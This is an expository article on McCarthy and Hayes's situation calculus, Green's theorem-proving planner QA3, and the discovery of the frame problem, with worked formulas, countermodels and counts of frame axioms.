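# The situation calculus and the frame problem

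## Logic as a language for a reasoning program

The situation calculus is a language of formal logic for describing how actions change the world. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set it out in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). They wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, from sentences in its memory, that a course of action would reach its goal. A situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. The sentences describe what holds in one situation and what would hold in the next if someone acted.

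John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes encountered the frame problem while describing the effects of actions in logic. For each action, they had to state both what it changes and what it leaves unchanged, and the number of statements grew quickly. Logicians and computer scientists worked on solutions over the following decades. Philosophers adopted the name for a much wider question about how a mind determines what is relevant without considering everything. A related concern in AI research is that a system may damage things nobody thought to mention in its goals.

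Why the difficulty arises at all depends on what it means for one sentence to follow from others.

### Models and countermodels

McCarthy and Hayes worked mainly in first-order logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) covers in full. A few definitions are enough here. A *predicate* stands for a property or a relation: if "at" is a two-place predicate, then at(Desk, Home) expresses that the desk is at home. *Connectives* build longer sentences out of shorter ones: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". *Quantifiers* express generality, with ∀x for "for every x" and ∃x for "there is an x". So the sentence

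∀x ∀y ∀z ((at(x, y) ∧ at(y, z)) → at(x, z))

means that whenever one thing is at a second, and the second is at a third, the first is at the third. A relation that behaves this way is *transitive*.

These symbols have no meaning without an *interpretation*, which consists of a set of objects, an object from that set for each name, and, for each two-place predicate, the set of pairs of objects that stand in that relation. The sentence at(Desk, Home) is true in an interpretation if the objects named Desk and Home, in that order, form a pair in the set for "at". An interpretation that makes a sentence true is a *model* of it. Premises *entail* a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every model of the premises. Entailment doesn't depend on the English meaning of "desk", so the sentences must supply any facts about desks that a program is to use.

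Suppose a program has just two premises, at(I, Desk) and at(Desk, Home). The conclusion at(I, Home) does not follow from them, although most people would say it does. Let I name object 1, Desk name object 2 and Home name object 3, and let "at" hold only of the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3). Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false. An interpretation like this is a *countermodel*, and a single one proves that the conclusion does not follow. The missing premise is that "at" is transitive. The countermodel violates this premise, and every interpretation that satisfies all three premises makes at(I, Home) true.

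A countermodel shows that a conclusion does not follow from the premises, which a failed search for a proof cannot show. First-order logic has rules of deduction that are *sound*, meaning that they yield only what the premises entail, and *complete*, meaning that they can yield everything the premises entail. A program can therefore find proofs by manipulating symbols, without considering interpretations. But no procedure can establish in every case that a proof does not exist, so a program that has searched for an hour without finding one may just need more time. Finding a countermodel ends the search and often reveals which premise someone forgot to write down.

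Adding a premise can remove a countermodel, as adding transitivity did, but it can never create one. Any interpretation that satisfies the larger set of premises also satisfies the smaller set, so a conclusion that was true in all models of the old premises is true in all models of the new ones. Adding premises therefore never removes conclusions, a property that logicians call *monotonicity* and Hayes called the extension property. Mathematicians want this property because a theorem about triangles should still hold when further facts about triangles are discovered.

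In everyday reasoning, people often drop a conclusion when they learn something new. A woman who left her car at home this morning concludes that it is there now, until her son rings to tell her he has taken it. A program that uses classical logic cannot drop the conclusion just by adding the son's message to its premises. If its earlier premises entailed that the car is at home, they still do, and the program now has a contradiction. In classical logic a contradiction entails every sentence, so a program that acts on what it can prove could then prove that it ought to do anything at all. To remove the contradiction, someone has to rewrite the premises.

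Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made monotonicity a main objection to logic as a basis for thinking. In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge* (1974), he argued that each new axiom in a logical system permits further conclusions, and that there is no direct way to add information about which conclusions the system should not draw. Adding axioms about relevance would not help, he argued, because all the unwanted theorems would remain, along with new theorems about their irrelevance. Researchers later developed nonmonotonic logics, but McCarthy had only classical logic to work with in the 1950s and 1960s.

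### The Advice Taker

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003) summarises McCarthy's plan as formalising commonsense reasoning with ideas from philosophical logic. His first proposal was the Advice Taker, a program he described in *Programs with Common Sense*, a paper for a 1958 symposium, published in 1959. Users were to improve the program's behaviour by giving it sentences, without rewriting it.

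The paper's example is a trip to the airport. Someone is sitting at a desk at home and wants to be at the airport. The premises give the whereabouts of the person, the desk, the car and the airport, some general rules about when one can walk or drive between two places, and the goal. From these the Advice Taker was to deduce

do(go(desk, car, walking))

and then carry it out. McCarthy was not trying to deduce that the traveller is at the airport. He wanted a sentence about what to do next.

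McCarthy also left out premises as specific as "one can drive from my home to the airport", so the program had to derive such facts from general rules. A county with 200 places would need 19,900 of these sentences, one for every pair. He thought that people surely do not keep them all in memory, and that it would be cheating to give them to the machine at the start.

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was at the symposium, remarked in *Discussion of the Paper* that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and rested on many unclear philosophical or "pseudo-philosophical" assumptions. He had no time to discuss those assumptions, so he criticized the paper's example instead.

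He began with "at". If it means something like "right next to", it is not transitive, and a program that applied the transitivity rule often enough would conclude that everything is next to everything else. McCarthy replied that he had meant only the relation between a place and a smaller place inside it. That covers the desk and the home, but a person sitting at a desk is not a smaller place inside it. Minsky raised the same difficulty in 1974 with "near". One would like to chain it a few times and then stop, and he complained that a logical system has no good way to express when to stop.

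Bar-Hillel also found it incredible that "walk to your car" could follow from the premises in any serious sense. He objected that a taxi might be cheaper, that the traveller might cancel the flight, and that the time of departure and the speed of the car matter. McCarthy answered that the logic was meant to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. He was right about the definition of entailment, since the deduction can be valid even if the possibility of a taxi casts doubt on the premises. But the objection still matters because entailment is monotonic. If the premises entail that the traveller should walk to the car, they still entail it after the news that the car has broken down is added.

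The question Bar-Hillel himself called decisive was how the machine would pick out, from many millions of stored facts, the few that should serve as premises. He did not believe that any program could divide all the facts in the universe into those relevant to a given problem and those irrelevant to it. McCarthy had put this question off to another paper. Philosophers later attached a very similar question to the frame problem.

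McCarthy's general defence was that the conceptual difficulties already arise in small examples, and that researchers could easily make the examples bigger once they had solved those difficulties. The first claim has held up well, since the frame problem came to light in an example about a telephone call. The second looks weaker, because sixteen years after the symposium Minsky's impression was that such systems could perform in simple cases but that the obstacles became overwhelming as the cases approached reality.

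McCarthy conceded the point about the unstated philosophy. He replied that anyone who programs a computer to learn from experience builds into it some epistemology, a theory of what knowledge is and how one acquires it. He doubted that programmers should wait for philosophers to settle the subject, since epistemology seemed to him less clear than programming.

### What to represent and how to search

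McCarthy and Hayes described their 1969 paper as partly an answer to Bar-Hillel. They assumed that the physical world exists and already contains some intelligent machines, namely people. They also assumed that the senses supply information about this world, that a machine can express this information internally, and that common sense and science are both approximately correct. In their view, the builder of an intelligent program should use all available knowledge to construct a program that knows things, and then compare its beliefs with our own, rather than begin by doubting everything, as Descartes did. They proposed that philosophers reject a theory of knowledge as too vague if nobody could turn it into a program, even in principle.

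They were fairly candid about the weakest of these commitments, the idea that intelligence works by handling facts. They acknowledged that we might be mistaken about our own minds and "only think we use facts", and that something might behave intelligently without being organised that way. They claimed only that programs that manipulate facts were the best bet.

McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into two parts. The *epistemological* part is a representation of the world in such a form that the solutions to problems follow from the facts it expresses. The *heuristic* part is the mechanism that uses this information to find the solution and decide what to do. In chess, nearly all the difficulty is heuristic, because the rules fit on a page and already determine the best move in every position. In planning a trip to the airport, the difficulty is mostly epistemological. The plan has two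 steps and a search would find it quickly, but it is far from clear how to write down what a traveller knows. McCarthy and Hayes judged that most research up to then had gone into the heuristic part, and their paper dealt only with the epistemological one.

McCarthy and Hayes also distinguished two ways a representation can be adequate. It is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts of interest. A description of every particle and the forces between them would qualify, but nobody could use it to record that John is at home or what his telephone number is. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine if it can express, in practice, the facts that the person or machine actually has. McCarthy and Hayes wanted an epistemologically adequate language for commonsense facts about causes, abilities and knowledge.

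The proposed program, called the reasoning program, would need both parts of intelligence. It has enough information to solve a problem if the sentences in its memory entail that some strategy will work. The program then searches for a strategy and a proof that it works, and acts once it has found both.

To set aside the problem of searching for proofs, McCarthy and Hayes imagined a simpler machine called the Missouri program, with the motto "Show me". A human experimenter supplies a proof line by line, and the machine checks each step. If the proof establishes that the machine ought to perform an action, the machine performs it.

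When a reasoning program finds no plan, the fault may lie in the search or in the sentences. The Missouri program is useful for telling these apart because the cleverest person available does the searching. If even that person cannot construct a proof, and a countermodel shows why, then the sentences lack something that faster computers or better search methods will not supply. The frame problem began as a gap of this sort.

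### Programs that nobody designed

McCarthy and Hayes described a way to create artificial intelligence without this philosophy, which was to simulate natural selection by mutating computer programs in a demanding environment until intelligence evolved. They wrote that the method had had no substantial success but might succeed, and that it seemed "a dangerous procedure" because a program whose intelligence its designer did not understand might get out of control.

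The remark takes up a single sentence, and it was not their main reason for preferring explicit representation. They found the attempt to understand intelligence more congenial and expected it to succeed sooner. Their forecast was wrong, since the most capable AI systems of the 2020s were produced by training on data, and their designers only partly understand how they work internally.

McCarthy continued to link control of artificial intelligence to understanding it. In a 1973 memorandum, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that people would be able to keep artificial intelligence from getting out of hand if they wanted to, and that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable one, even in wartime. He thought little could be done about control yet, because any technology for it should rest on a better understanding of how intelligence works. He still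 held that researchers should begin with the epistemological part, and regretted having persuaded so few of them. The claim that nobody would gain is the weakest part of his argument, because a developer may well gain from a system that is only probably controllable. McCarthy did not discuss that case.

The technical objections to evolved programs were about representation. Lawrence Fogel had evolved small automata, machines defined by a list of internal states and the transitions between them, to predict the next symbol in a simple sequence. These automata had fewer than ten states, while an ordinary computer program, viewed as an automaton, has between 2 to the power of 100,000 and 2 to the power of 10 million. McCarthy and Hayes had a similar complaint about researchers who equated intelligence with predicting a sequence from its past. A person who correctly foresees the course of a football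 game predicts that one team is tiring and will start to fumble, not each flicker of light and shadow. A machine fed raw experience would first have to arrive at descriptions at that level, which they considered harder than anything the sequence predictors had attempted.

McCarthy and Hayes objected to R. M. Friedberg's experiments, which altered programs by random mutation, because a desirable change in behaviour often does not correspond to any small change in a program's machine code. Learning one new fact may affect what a reasoning program does in a great many circumstances, and no small mutation has that effect. If the program instead stores its knowledge as sentences, the fact can be added as one more sentence, and the program can derive its consequences. McCarthy had earlier wanted the Advice Taker to work this way. The method works well as long as new facts only add to what the program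 should believe, but a program often needs to be told that an action has made something it believed no longer true.

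## The situation calculus of 1969

The situation calculus handles change by adding a situation as an argument to every statement that can become false. Instead of at(Car, Home), a program stores at(Car, Home, S0), where S0 names a situation. If someone drives the car away, the program can add ¬at(Car, Home, S1), where S1 names a later situation. The two sentences are consistent because they describe different situations, so the program doesn't have to withdraw the first. Adding the second would still produce a contradiction if the program had already concluded that the car was at home in S1.

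### Situations and fluents

The idea of a situation as a complete state of the world goes back to McCarthy's *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* (1963). McCarthy compared a situation to a point in phase space, which in physics gives the position and velocity of everything in a system and, together with the laws of motion, determines its whole future. Nobody can describe such a state completely, and McCarthy provided no notation for doing so. His memo, written with the Advice Taker in mind, uses sentences that each give one fact about a situation, such as raining(s) or time(s) = 1963.7205. It also uses rough laws of everyday life, such as that a person outside in the rain will get wet.

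McCarthy and Hayes kept this definition in 1969 and stressed that it had to cover situations that never come about. In their example, someone has offered a Mr Smith $250 for his car. He will refuse, but to decide this he has to consider the situation in which he accepts. Much about that situation is left open, including his state of mind and how quickly he would get back to his office, but enough is settled for him to see that he should not sell.

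A *fluent* is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. McCarthy borrowed the word from Newton, who used it for a quantity that depends on time. A *propositional* fluent, such as raining, returns true or false. Other fluents return numbers or situations. Time is itself a fluent, so several situations can have the same time. Someone choosing between the bus and the train, for example, needs to compare the situations that each choice would lead to at five o'clock.

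In 1963 McCarthy used three operators to describe actions. cause(π) is true in a situation that will lead to one in which the fluent π holds. can(p, π) means that person p can make π true, and canult(p, π) means that p can ultimately make π true. In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws* he applied them to a monkey in a room with a box and bananas hanging out of reach. From seven premises he proved canult(Monkey, has(Monkey, Bananas)). This conclusion includes neither moving the box nor climbing onto it, so finding out what the monkey should do requires going back through the proof.

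### The result of an action

In 1969 McCarthy and Hayes introduced the function result(p, σ, s), whose value is the situation that results when person p carries out σ, an action or a longer strategy, starting in situation s. The function has no value if σ never finishes. If the action itself specifies who performs it, the function can be shortened to result(a, s), the situation that follows action a in situation s.

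With this function McCarthy and Hayes could write down what it takes to open a safe with a key:

(has(p, k, s) ∧ fits(k, x) ∧ at(p, x, s)) → open(x, result(opens(p, x, k), s))

The formula means that for any person p, key k, safe x and situation s, if p has k in s, k fits x, and p is at x in s, then x is open in the situation that results when p opens it with k. The predicates has, at and open take a situation as an argument because their truth can change. The predicate fits does not, since a key that fits a safe normally goes on fitting it.

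A sentence like this, which specifies what an action changes and under what conditions, is an *effect axiom*. If someone tries the wrong key, this axiom doesn't determine whether the safe stays shut or opens.

### Strategies

Actions combine into strategies, which McCarthy and Hayes wrote like programs in ALGOL, a programming language of the period. The simplest strategy is a list: move the box under the bananas, climb onto it, reach. A longer one takes a man called John home from his office. He walks 17 blocks south, turns right and keeps walking until he comes to Chestnut Street. With modern loops in place of their "go to" statements, the program is:

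```
face(South);  n := 0;
while n < 17 do
    begin walk-a-block;  n := n + 1 end;
turn-right;
repeat walk-a-block until the sign reads "Chestnut Street"
```

The counter n exists only in John's head. To reason about the program, McCarthy and Hayes replaced each action with an assignment to s, so that walk-a-block became s := result(walk-a-block, s). A computer executes n := n + 1 by changing its own memory, but it can execute an assignment to s only by doing something in the world. Reading the street sign requires an observation, which is also an action.

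Methods for proving programs correct apply to a plan in this form. McCarthy and Hayes used a method by the computer scientist Zohar Manna, which turns the program, a starting condition (John is at his office) and a final condition (John is at home) into a sentence of first-order logic. A proof of that sentence establishes that the walk ends and that it ends at home. The premises must include the layout of the streets, the effects of each action and a principle of induction for the 17 blocks. They must also include the fact that Chestnut Street is a finite number of blocks away, because otherwise John might walk for ever. McCarthy and Hayes thought this fact might require second-order logic, which can generalise over properties as well as objects.

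McCarthy and Hayes thought their formalism improved on earlier ones in its treatment of loops and of strategies in which the agent has to find something out.

### The combination safe

Suppose the safe opens with a combination. It is tempting to copy the axiom for the key and require that p *have* the combination. But a combination is a number, and McCarthy and Hayes could not see what it would mean for someone to have 34125. The condition is also unnecessary, because anybody who works the dial according to the right number will open the safe. They therefore wrote:

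(at(p, x, s) ∧ csafe(x)) → open(x, result(opens2(p, x, combination(x)), s))

Here csafe(x) means that x is a combination safe, and opens2 is the act of dialling a given number on it. The axiom is true, but a program with no other information would conclude that any burglar can open any combination safe simply by dialling its combination.

What the burglar lacks is a *feasible* strategy, one that he has the knowledge and ability to carry out. McCarthy and Hayes added a fluent, idea-of-combination(p, x, s), for whatever p believes the combination of x to be in situation s. Dialling "the combination" is not feasible for p, who may not know it. Dialling p's own idea of the combination is feasible, but the axiom does not entail that this will open the safe, since the idea may be wrong. To express that p knows the combination, they wrote:

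idea-of-combination(p, x, s) = combination(x)

Given this equation, the program can substitute the left-hand side for the right-hand side in the axiom and conclude that the feasible action opens the safe. Learning the combination is then a change like any other, in which some action leads to a situation where the equation is true.

Under this definition, a lucky guess counts as knowledge. This is harmless for opening safes, because a correct guess opens the safe just as well as a justified belief. The planning program still needs premises that imply the equation, and it will rarely have them for a guess.

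The device has a more serious drawback, which McCarthy and Hayes acknowledged. It needs a separate function for each kind of thing a person might know, such as combinations or telephone numbers. A single function idea-of, applicable to anything, would not work, because their language allows equals to replace equals everywhere (*referential transparency*). If the combination is 34125, then p's idea of the combination would have to be the same as p's idea of 34125, and anyone who understood the number would know how to open the safe. English does not permit this replacement. George IV wondered whether Scott was the author of *Waverley*, but not whether Scott was Scott. McCarthy and Hayes expected that reasoning programs would eventually need a language with similar restrictions.

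### Planning by proof

The Missouri program would have waited for a person to supply its proofs. At the Stanford Research Institute, Cordell Green had a program called QA3 find them, as he described in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving* (1969). His simplest example concerns an object that a robot can push from one place to another. If the object is a box and the places are B, C and D, the premises are:

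1. at(Box, B, S0)
2. ∀s (at(Box, B, s) → at(Box, C, result(push(B, C), s)))
3. ∀s (at(Box, C, s) → at(Box, D, result(push(C, D), s)))

The goal is to get the box to D. Green stated this goal as a theorem to prove, ∃s at(Box, D, s), which means that there is a situation in which the box is at D.

The proof takes two steps. Premise 2 holds for every situation, so it holds for S0, and with premise 1 it gives

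at(Box, C, result(push(B, C), S0)).

Premise 3 also holds for every situation, including the one just named. Putting that name in place of s gives

at(Box, D, result(push(C, D), result(push(B, C), S0))).

So a situation of the required kind exists, and its name contains the plan. Read from the inside outwards, the name describes the robot starting in S0, pushing the box from B to C, and then pushing it from C to D. The second push requires only that the box is at C, where the first push puts it.

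QA3 worked in the opposite direction. It used *resolution*, a rule that takes "A or B" and "not A or C" and derives "B or C". The program assumed that the goal was false and looked for a contradiction, while Green's "answer literal" kept a record of the plan as it grew:

1. The box is not at D in s, or s is an answer.
2. The box is not at C in s, or result(push(C, D), s) is an answer.
3. The box is not at B in s, or result(push(C, D), result(push(B, C), s)) is an answer.

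The box is at B in S0, which rules out the first half of the last line and leaves the finished plan. Here the program found the final action first and worked back to the start. When Green gave it the monkey's problem, it returned a term containing all three actions in order. McCarthy's 1963 proof had shown only that the monkey could succeed.

Finding a proof could be hard even when the premises were sufficient. Green tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With one set of 13 axioms, QA3 solved the three-disc version easily. It generated 98 intermediate formulas, kept 25 and found the seven moves. But several people had written axioms for the puzzle, and many of their versions led to no solution. McCarthy and Hayes had separated what a program knows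 from how it searches, but in practice the success of the search could depend on how someone wrote down the knowledge.

A proof that a goal situation exists may also fail to contain a usable plan. Green considered a machine whose first action takes it to one of two places, but no one knows which in advance. From each place, a different second action leads to the goal. QA3 could prove that the goal was reachable, but it answered only that one of the two sequences would work. Green added axioms for a test and a conditional action, and made the prover reject either-or answers. The resulting plan was to take the first action, check the machine's location and choose the second action accordingly. He treated missing information in a similar way. A robot that can reach B but knows no path from there to C can plan to go to B, ask for a path and follow the one it is given.

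In the online debate that followed Sandewall's *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* (1997), Hayes pointed out that reading a plan off the name of a situation also requires every function that leads from one situation to another to stand for an action. His counterexample was a law that whenever the stock market is high, it will later be low. To use this law, a theorem prover introduces a function, which Hayes called greenspan, from a situation in which the market is high to a later one in which it is low. It can then prove that a situation with a low market exists and name it greenspan(S0), but greenspan is not something an agent can do. The language of 1969 has no principled way to separate such functions from actions, although Hayes accepted that one could add a predicate to mark the difference.

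### The duel

McCarthy and Hayes themselves had a doubt about result. They imagined asking someone how he would feel if he challenged another man to a duel and the man accepted. He might reply that he cannot imagine the state of mind in which he would do it, and that his feelings would depend on whether the words came out as though somebody else controlled his voice or he had taken a drug that made him belligerent for a long time. The starting situation and the action do not determine how he would feel, because he would not issue the challenge unless something else about the situation were different, and result(a, s) has no place to record what. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that result is defined only in certain representations of the world, not in the world itself, and called this "a blemish".

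The blemish matters more for some fluents than for others. A safe is open after someone turns the right key in it, whatever his reason for turning it, but the challenger's mood depends heavily on why he spoke. Whoever writes the axioms can leave the mood out. He will then be furious in some models and bewildered in others, so no conclusion about his mood will follow. This is adequate for a plan that does not depend on how he feels, but the philosophical difficulty remains, because each model still contains exactly one situation that results from the challenge.

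Chance causes a related problem. In the debate that Sandewall edited, the computer scientist Vladimir Lifschitz imagines having a few coins in each of two pockets and asks whether the coin he takes out will have the same value whichever pocket he chooses. This could mean asking whether the values might match or whether they must, and a function that returns only one resulting situation cannot express the difference. Ray Reiter, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, replied that one could instead use a relation between an action, a situation and each situation that the action might lead to.

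### Snapshots and histories

Reiter used the word "situation" differently from McCarthy and Hayes. "A situation is a finite sequence of actions. Period," he wrote in the same debate, adding that it is a history and not a snapshot. Hayes correctly objected that this differed from the 1969 idea, and he argued that the two formalisms needed different names. Reiter's version is now a standard one, partly because he used it to solve the frame problem for a large class of cases.

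Lespérance (2024), in *Reasoning about Actions in the Situation Calculus*, teaches Reiter's version with a robot and three rooms. The robot starts in room A. The door to room B is open, the door to room C is shut, and a button in B opens all the doors. Reiter writes do(a, s) where McCarthy and Hayes have result(a, s). In the older notation, one of the robot's possible situations is:

result(goto(C), result(goto(A), result(openAllDoors, result(goto(B), S0))))

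S0 is the situation before any action, and all other situations branch from it in an infinite tree, with one branch for each possible next action. If the robot walks from A to B and back, it is in a new situation, even if every fluent has the value it had at the start. On the snapshot reading, two courses of action can lead to the same situation if they leave the world in exactly the same state. Mikhail Soutchanski, who defended Reiter's version in the debate, described a snapshot as a class of equivalent situations. For example, a lamp that is either on or off has two snapshots, but flipping its switch repeatedly can produce infinitely many histories.

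Whether situations are snapshots or histories affects what a program can reason about. In Green's proof a reader can see the plan in the name of the final situation, but on the snapshot reading the plan is not a property of that situation, which may have another name containing other actions. If situations are histories, the actions belong to the situation itself, so a sentence can be about all plans of a certain kind, or about what happened earlier in a given plan. Soutchanski's example was a robot that looks back over its actions to work out why the last one failed. However, defining the tree of situations requires second-order logic, which is stronger than first-order logic.

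Histories also exclude functions like greenspan, because only an action leads from one situation to another. A fall in the stock market therefore has to count as an action by somebody or by nature. Reiter accepted this, and gave the example of a dog that eats the sandwich a robot is supposed to fetch. The planner's programmer then has to keep the dog's actions out of the robot's plans.

This reading also changes the analysis of the duel. The situation after the challenge is definite, because it is the earlier sequence of actions with the challenge added at the end. It is still unsettled which fluents hold there, including the one for how the challenger feels.

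## How the frame problem was found

In Green's example, the first push puts the box where it has to be for the second push. In most plans, though, an action depends on something that was true at the start and that the earlier actions did not change. McCarthy and Hayes came across the frame problem when they tried to prove that a plan of this kind would work.

### The telephone call

The plan is to look up someone's number in the telephone book and then dial it. McCarthy and Hayes used letters for the two people. With the caller named Ann and the other person Bill, and with the notation slightly shortened, their premises were:

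1. has(Ann, Book, S0)
2. listed(Bill, Book, S0)
3. ∀s ((has(Ann, Book, s) ∧ listed(Bill, Book, s)) → idea-of-number(Ann, Bill, result(lookup(Bill), s)) = number(Bill))
4. ∀s ∀x ((at(Bill, Home, s) ∧ has(Ann, x, s) ∧ telephone(x)) → in-conversation(Ann, Bill, result(dial(number(Bill)), s)))
5. at(Bill, Home, S0)
6. telephone(Telephone)
7. has(Ann, Telephone, S0)

Premise 3 is the effect axiom for looking up a number. If Ann has the book and Bill is listed in it, her idea of his number is correct afterwards. Premise 4 is the effect axiom for dialling. If Bill is at home and Ann has a telephone, dialling his number puts them in conversation.

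Let S1 stand for result(lookup(Bill), S0), the situation after Ann has looked up the number. The conclusion to prove is that she reaches Bill by dialling what she then believes his number to be:

in-conversation(Ann, Bill, result(dial(idea-of-number(Ann, Bill, S1)), S1))

Premises 1, 2 and 3 entail that Ann's idea of the number in S1 is Bill's number, so dialling one is the same action as dialling the other. Premise 4, with S1 in place of s and Telephone in place of x, would then finish the proof if Bill were at home and Ann had the telephone in S1. But premises 5 and 7 give these facts only for S0, and no premise rules out that Ann loses her telephone by opening the book.

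A countermodel confirms that the seven premises cannot prove that the plan works. It has three situations, Start, Stranded and Talking. S0 is Start, where Ann has the only telephone and Bill is at home. Looking up the number in Start leads to Stranded, where Ann has no telephone. Dialling Bill's number in Start leads to Talking, where the two are in conversation. Every other action leaves the situation as it was, and Ann's idea of the number is correct throughout. All seven premises are true in this interpretation, but Ann never reaches Bill by following the plan, because dialling in Stranded changes nothing. In another countermodel, Ann keeps the telephone but Bill goes out while she looks up the number. The proof therefore needs two more facts: after Ann looks up the number, she still has the telephone and Bill is still at home.

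Premise 6 does not cause this problem because telephone(x) has no situation argument. Omitting the argument amounts to assuming that no action turns a telephone into something else. The premises treat Bill's number the same way. This is a simple way to make facts last, but it cannot work for possessions and whereabouts, which some actions change.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by rewriting premise 3. With s′ for result(lookup(Bill), s), the new version is:

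∀s ∀x ∀y ((at(Bill, y, s) ∧ has(Ann, x, s) ∧ has(Ann, Book, s) ∧ listed(Bill, Book, s)) → (at(Bill, y, s′) ∧ has(Ann, x, s′) ∧ idea-of-number(Ann, Bill, s′) = number(Bill)))

The added clauses state that after Ann looks up the number, Bill is still where he was and Ann still has whatever she had. The proof now works, but McCarthy and Hayes called the additions "quite ad hoc". They had chosen these two facts because they knew which proof had failed. If Ann also had to speak French to Bill, they would have needed another clause saying that reading the telephone book had not made her forget French.

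McCarthy had made the same kind of repair six years earlier, without comment. In *Situations, Actions, and Causal Laws*, the monkey can reach the bananas only if it is on the box while the box is under them. The axiom for climbing therefore includes the position of the box:

(at(v, u) ∧ climbs(p, v)) → cause(at(v, u) ∧ on(p, v))

Under McCarthy's axiom for climbing, if p climbs onto v while v is at u, then p will be on v and v will still be at u. Without the last clause the proof would fail, because the axioms would allow the box to move as the monkey climbed. McCarthy does not discuss this clause in the memo. Only one fact had to persist, and it fitted into an axiom he needed anyway, so it was easy to miss that he had run into a general problem.

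### Counting the frame axioms

McCarthy and Hayes returned to the difficulty in a later section of their paper, headed "The Frame Problem". They observed that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write mn conditions, each specifying that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. Such a condition is now called a *frame axiom*.

Suppose a program has to reason about 20 actions and 50 true-or-false fluents, and each action changes two of the fluents. There are 20 × 50 = 1,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. In 40 pairs the action changes the fluent. Each of the other 960 needs a frame axiom because the action leaves the fluent unchanged. If staying true and staying false require separate axioms, the total is 1,920.

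In *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) estimate that A actions and F fluents require about 2 × A × F frame axioms. In one of their examples, an object's colour does not change when someone opens a door, uses the phone or elects a new Prime Minister of Canada. Even some of the 40 pairs with an effect may need frame axioms, because effects are often conditional. Dropping a fragile object breaks it, for example, so a further axiom must state that a sturdy object stays whole when dropped.

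The program also needs more frame axioms whenever it is given a new action or fluent. A new action with two effects requires two effect axioms and 48 frame axioms, or 96 if truth and falsity need separate axioms. A new fluent that none of the 20 actions affects requires 20 frame axioms, or 40. McCarthy had wanted people to be able to teach the Advice Taker a fact with a single sentence.

McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, wrote out a small set of axioms for moving and painting blocks. There are two effect axioms, which hold for every block x, location l, colour c and situation s:

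- (clear(top(x), s) ∧ clear(l, s) ∧ ¬tooheavy(x)) → loc(x, result(move(x, l), s)) = l
- color(x, result(paint(x, c), s)) = c

They need four frame axioms, which hold for every block y as well:

- color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)
- y ≠ x → loc(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = loc(y, s)
- loc(y, result(paint(x, c), s)) = loc(y, s)
- y ≠ x → color(y, result(paint(x, c), s)) = color(y, s)

Suppose someone paints a red block blue and then moves it to a clear shelf. The effect axioms entail that the block ends up on the shelf if it is light enough and has nothing on top of it. They don't entail that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving a block changes its colour. The first frame axiom rules this out. Because the axioms use variables, the same four would cover a million blocks, so the number of axioms grows only with the number of kinds of action and kinds of property.

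These axioms do not quite state everything that stays the same, although McCarthy described them as doing so. If a block is too heavy to move, no axiom determines where it is after someone tries to move it. Frame axioms can also be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of moving an object into a pot of paint, which changes the object's colour, so the first frame axiom would need an exception.

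Hayes restated the problem in *The Frame Problem and Related Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (1973). He called a sentence a "law of motion" if it allows one to infer what holds after an event from what held before it. Effect axioms and frame axioms are both laws of motion, and the frame problem is to find an adequate collection of them. Hayes had some hope of a general answer because most events change very little, which is also why the example has 960 frame axioms and only 40 effects. A list of the changes would be short, but classical logic does not allow one to infer that whatever is missing from the list has stayed the same.

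In an abstract for *The Frame Problem Today*, McCarthy argued that long lists of frame axioms must be unnecessary, because people are not conscious of large numbers of such facts and leave them out when they describe the effects of actions to each other. This is good evidence that a short description can be enough for a listener who already has common sense, but weaker evidence about what that common sense consists of, since people may well know things they are not conscious of knowing.

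### Writing the axioms and reasoning with them

Frame axioms create two problems. The *representational problem* is that there are too many of them to write. The *inferential problem* is that a program may have to do too much computation to establish which facts still hold. Solving one does not necessarily solve the other. A short program could print all 1,920 axioms from a table of which actions affect which fluents, and the axioms would use a negligible part of a modern computer's memory. But the theorem prover would still have to use them one at a time.

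Bertram Raphael's group at the Stanford Research Institute ran into both problems almost at once, because its first robot planned with Green's QA3. Raphael (1970) reported in *Research and Applications* that this method became extremely inefficient in all but the most trivial situations, mainly because of the frame problem. In his example, a robot goes from A to C while a box stands at B. Once the robot has moved, the program can no longer derive the box's location. It needs an axiom that other objects stay put when the robot moves, and it has to apply that axiom after every step. Raphael complained of the "prodigious set of axioms" this took and of the effort needed to "drag along" the unaffected facts. He credited Green with the group's early realisation that the problem was important.

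A program can avoid frame axioms by storing a complete description of every situation it considers, but Raphael calculated that this would be impractical too. Suppose a description contains 1,000 facts, six actions are plausible at each point, and a typical task takes four actions. The program then has to consider about 1,000 situations, and their descriptions contain about a million facts in total, nearly all of them copies. If each action changes three facts, storing only the changes takes about 3,000 entries. But the program must then work out which of the original facts are still true after a series of changes, and Raphael thought this would require a lot of extra machinery.

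Raphael compared the frame problem to finding a winning move in chess, where a straightforward method exists but is far too slow to be useful. He took the problem to be finding a practical method. McCarthy and Hayes had raised it as a question about representation, the epistemological part of intelligence, so by 1970 the term already had a broader and a narrower use.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that most steps of a logical proof about time would show that something was still true. McCarthy replied in notes filed with *The Frame Problem Today*. Suppose a robot has moved blocks 1,000 times and needs to know the colour of one block. Applying a frame axiom to each move takes 1,000 steps. But if the language can also refer to sets of fluents and sequences of actions, the program can prove a general theorem that any sequence of moves affects only locations. After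 that, showing that the colour is unchanged takes one step.

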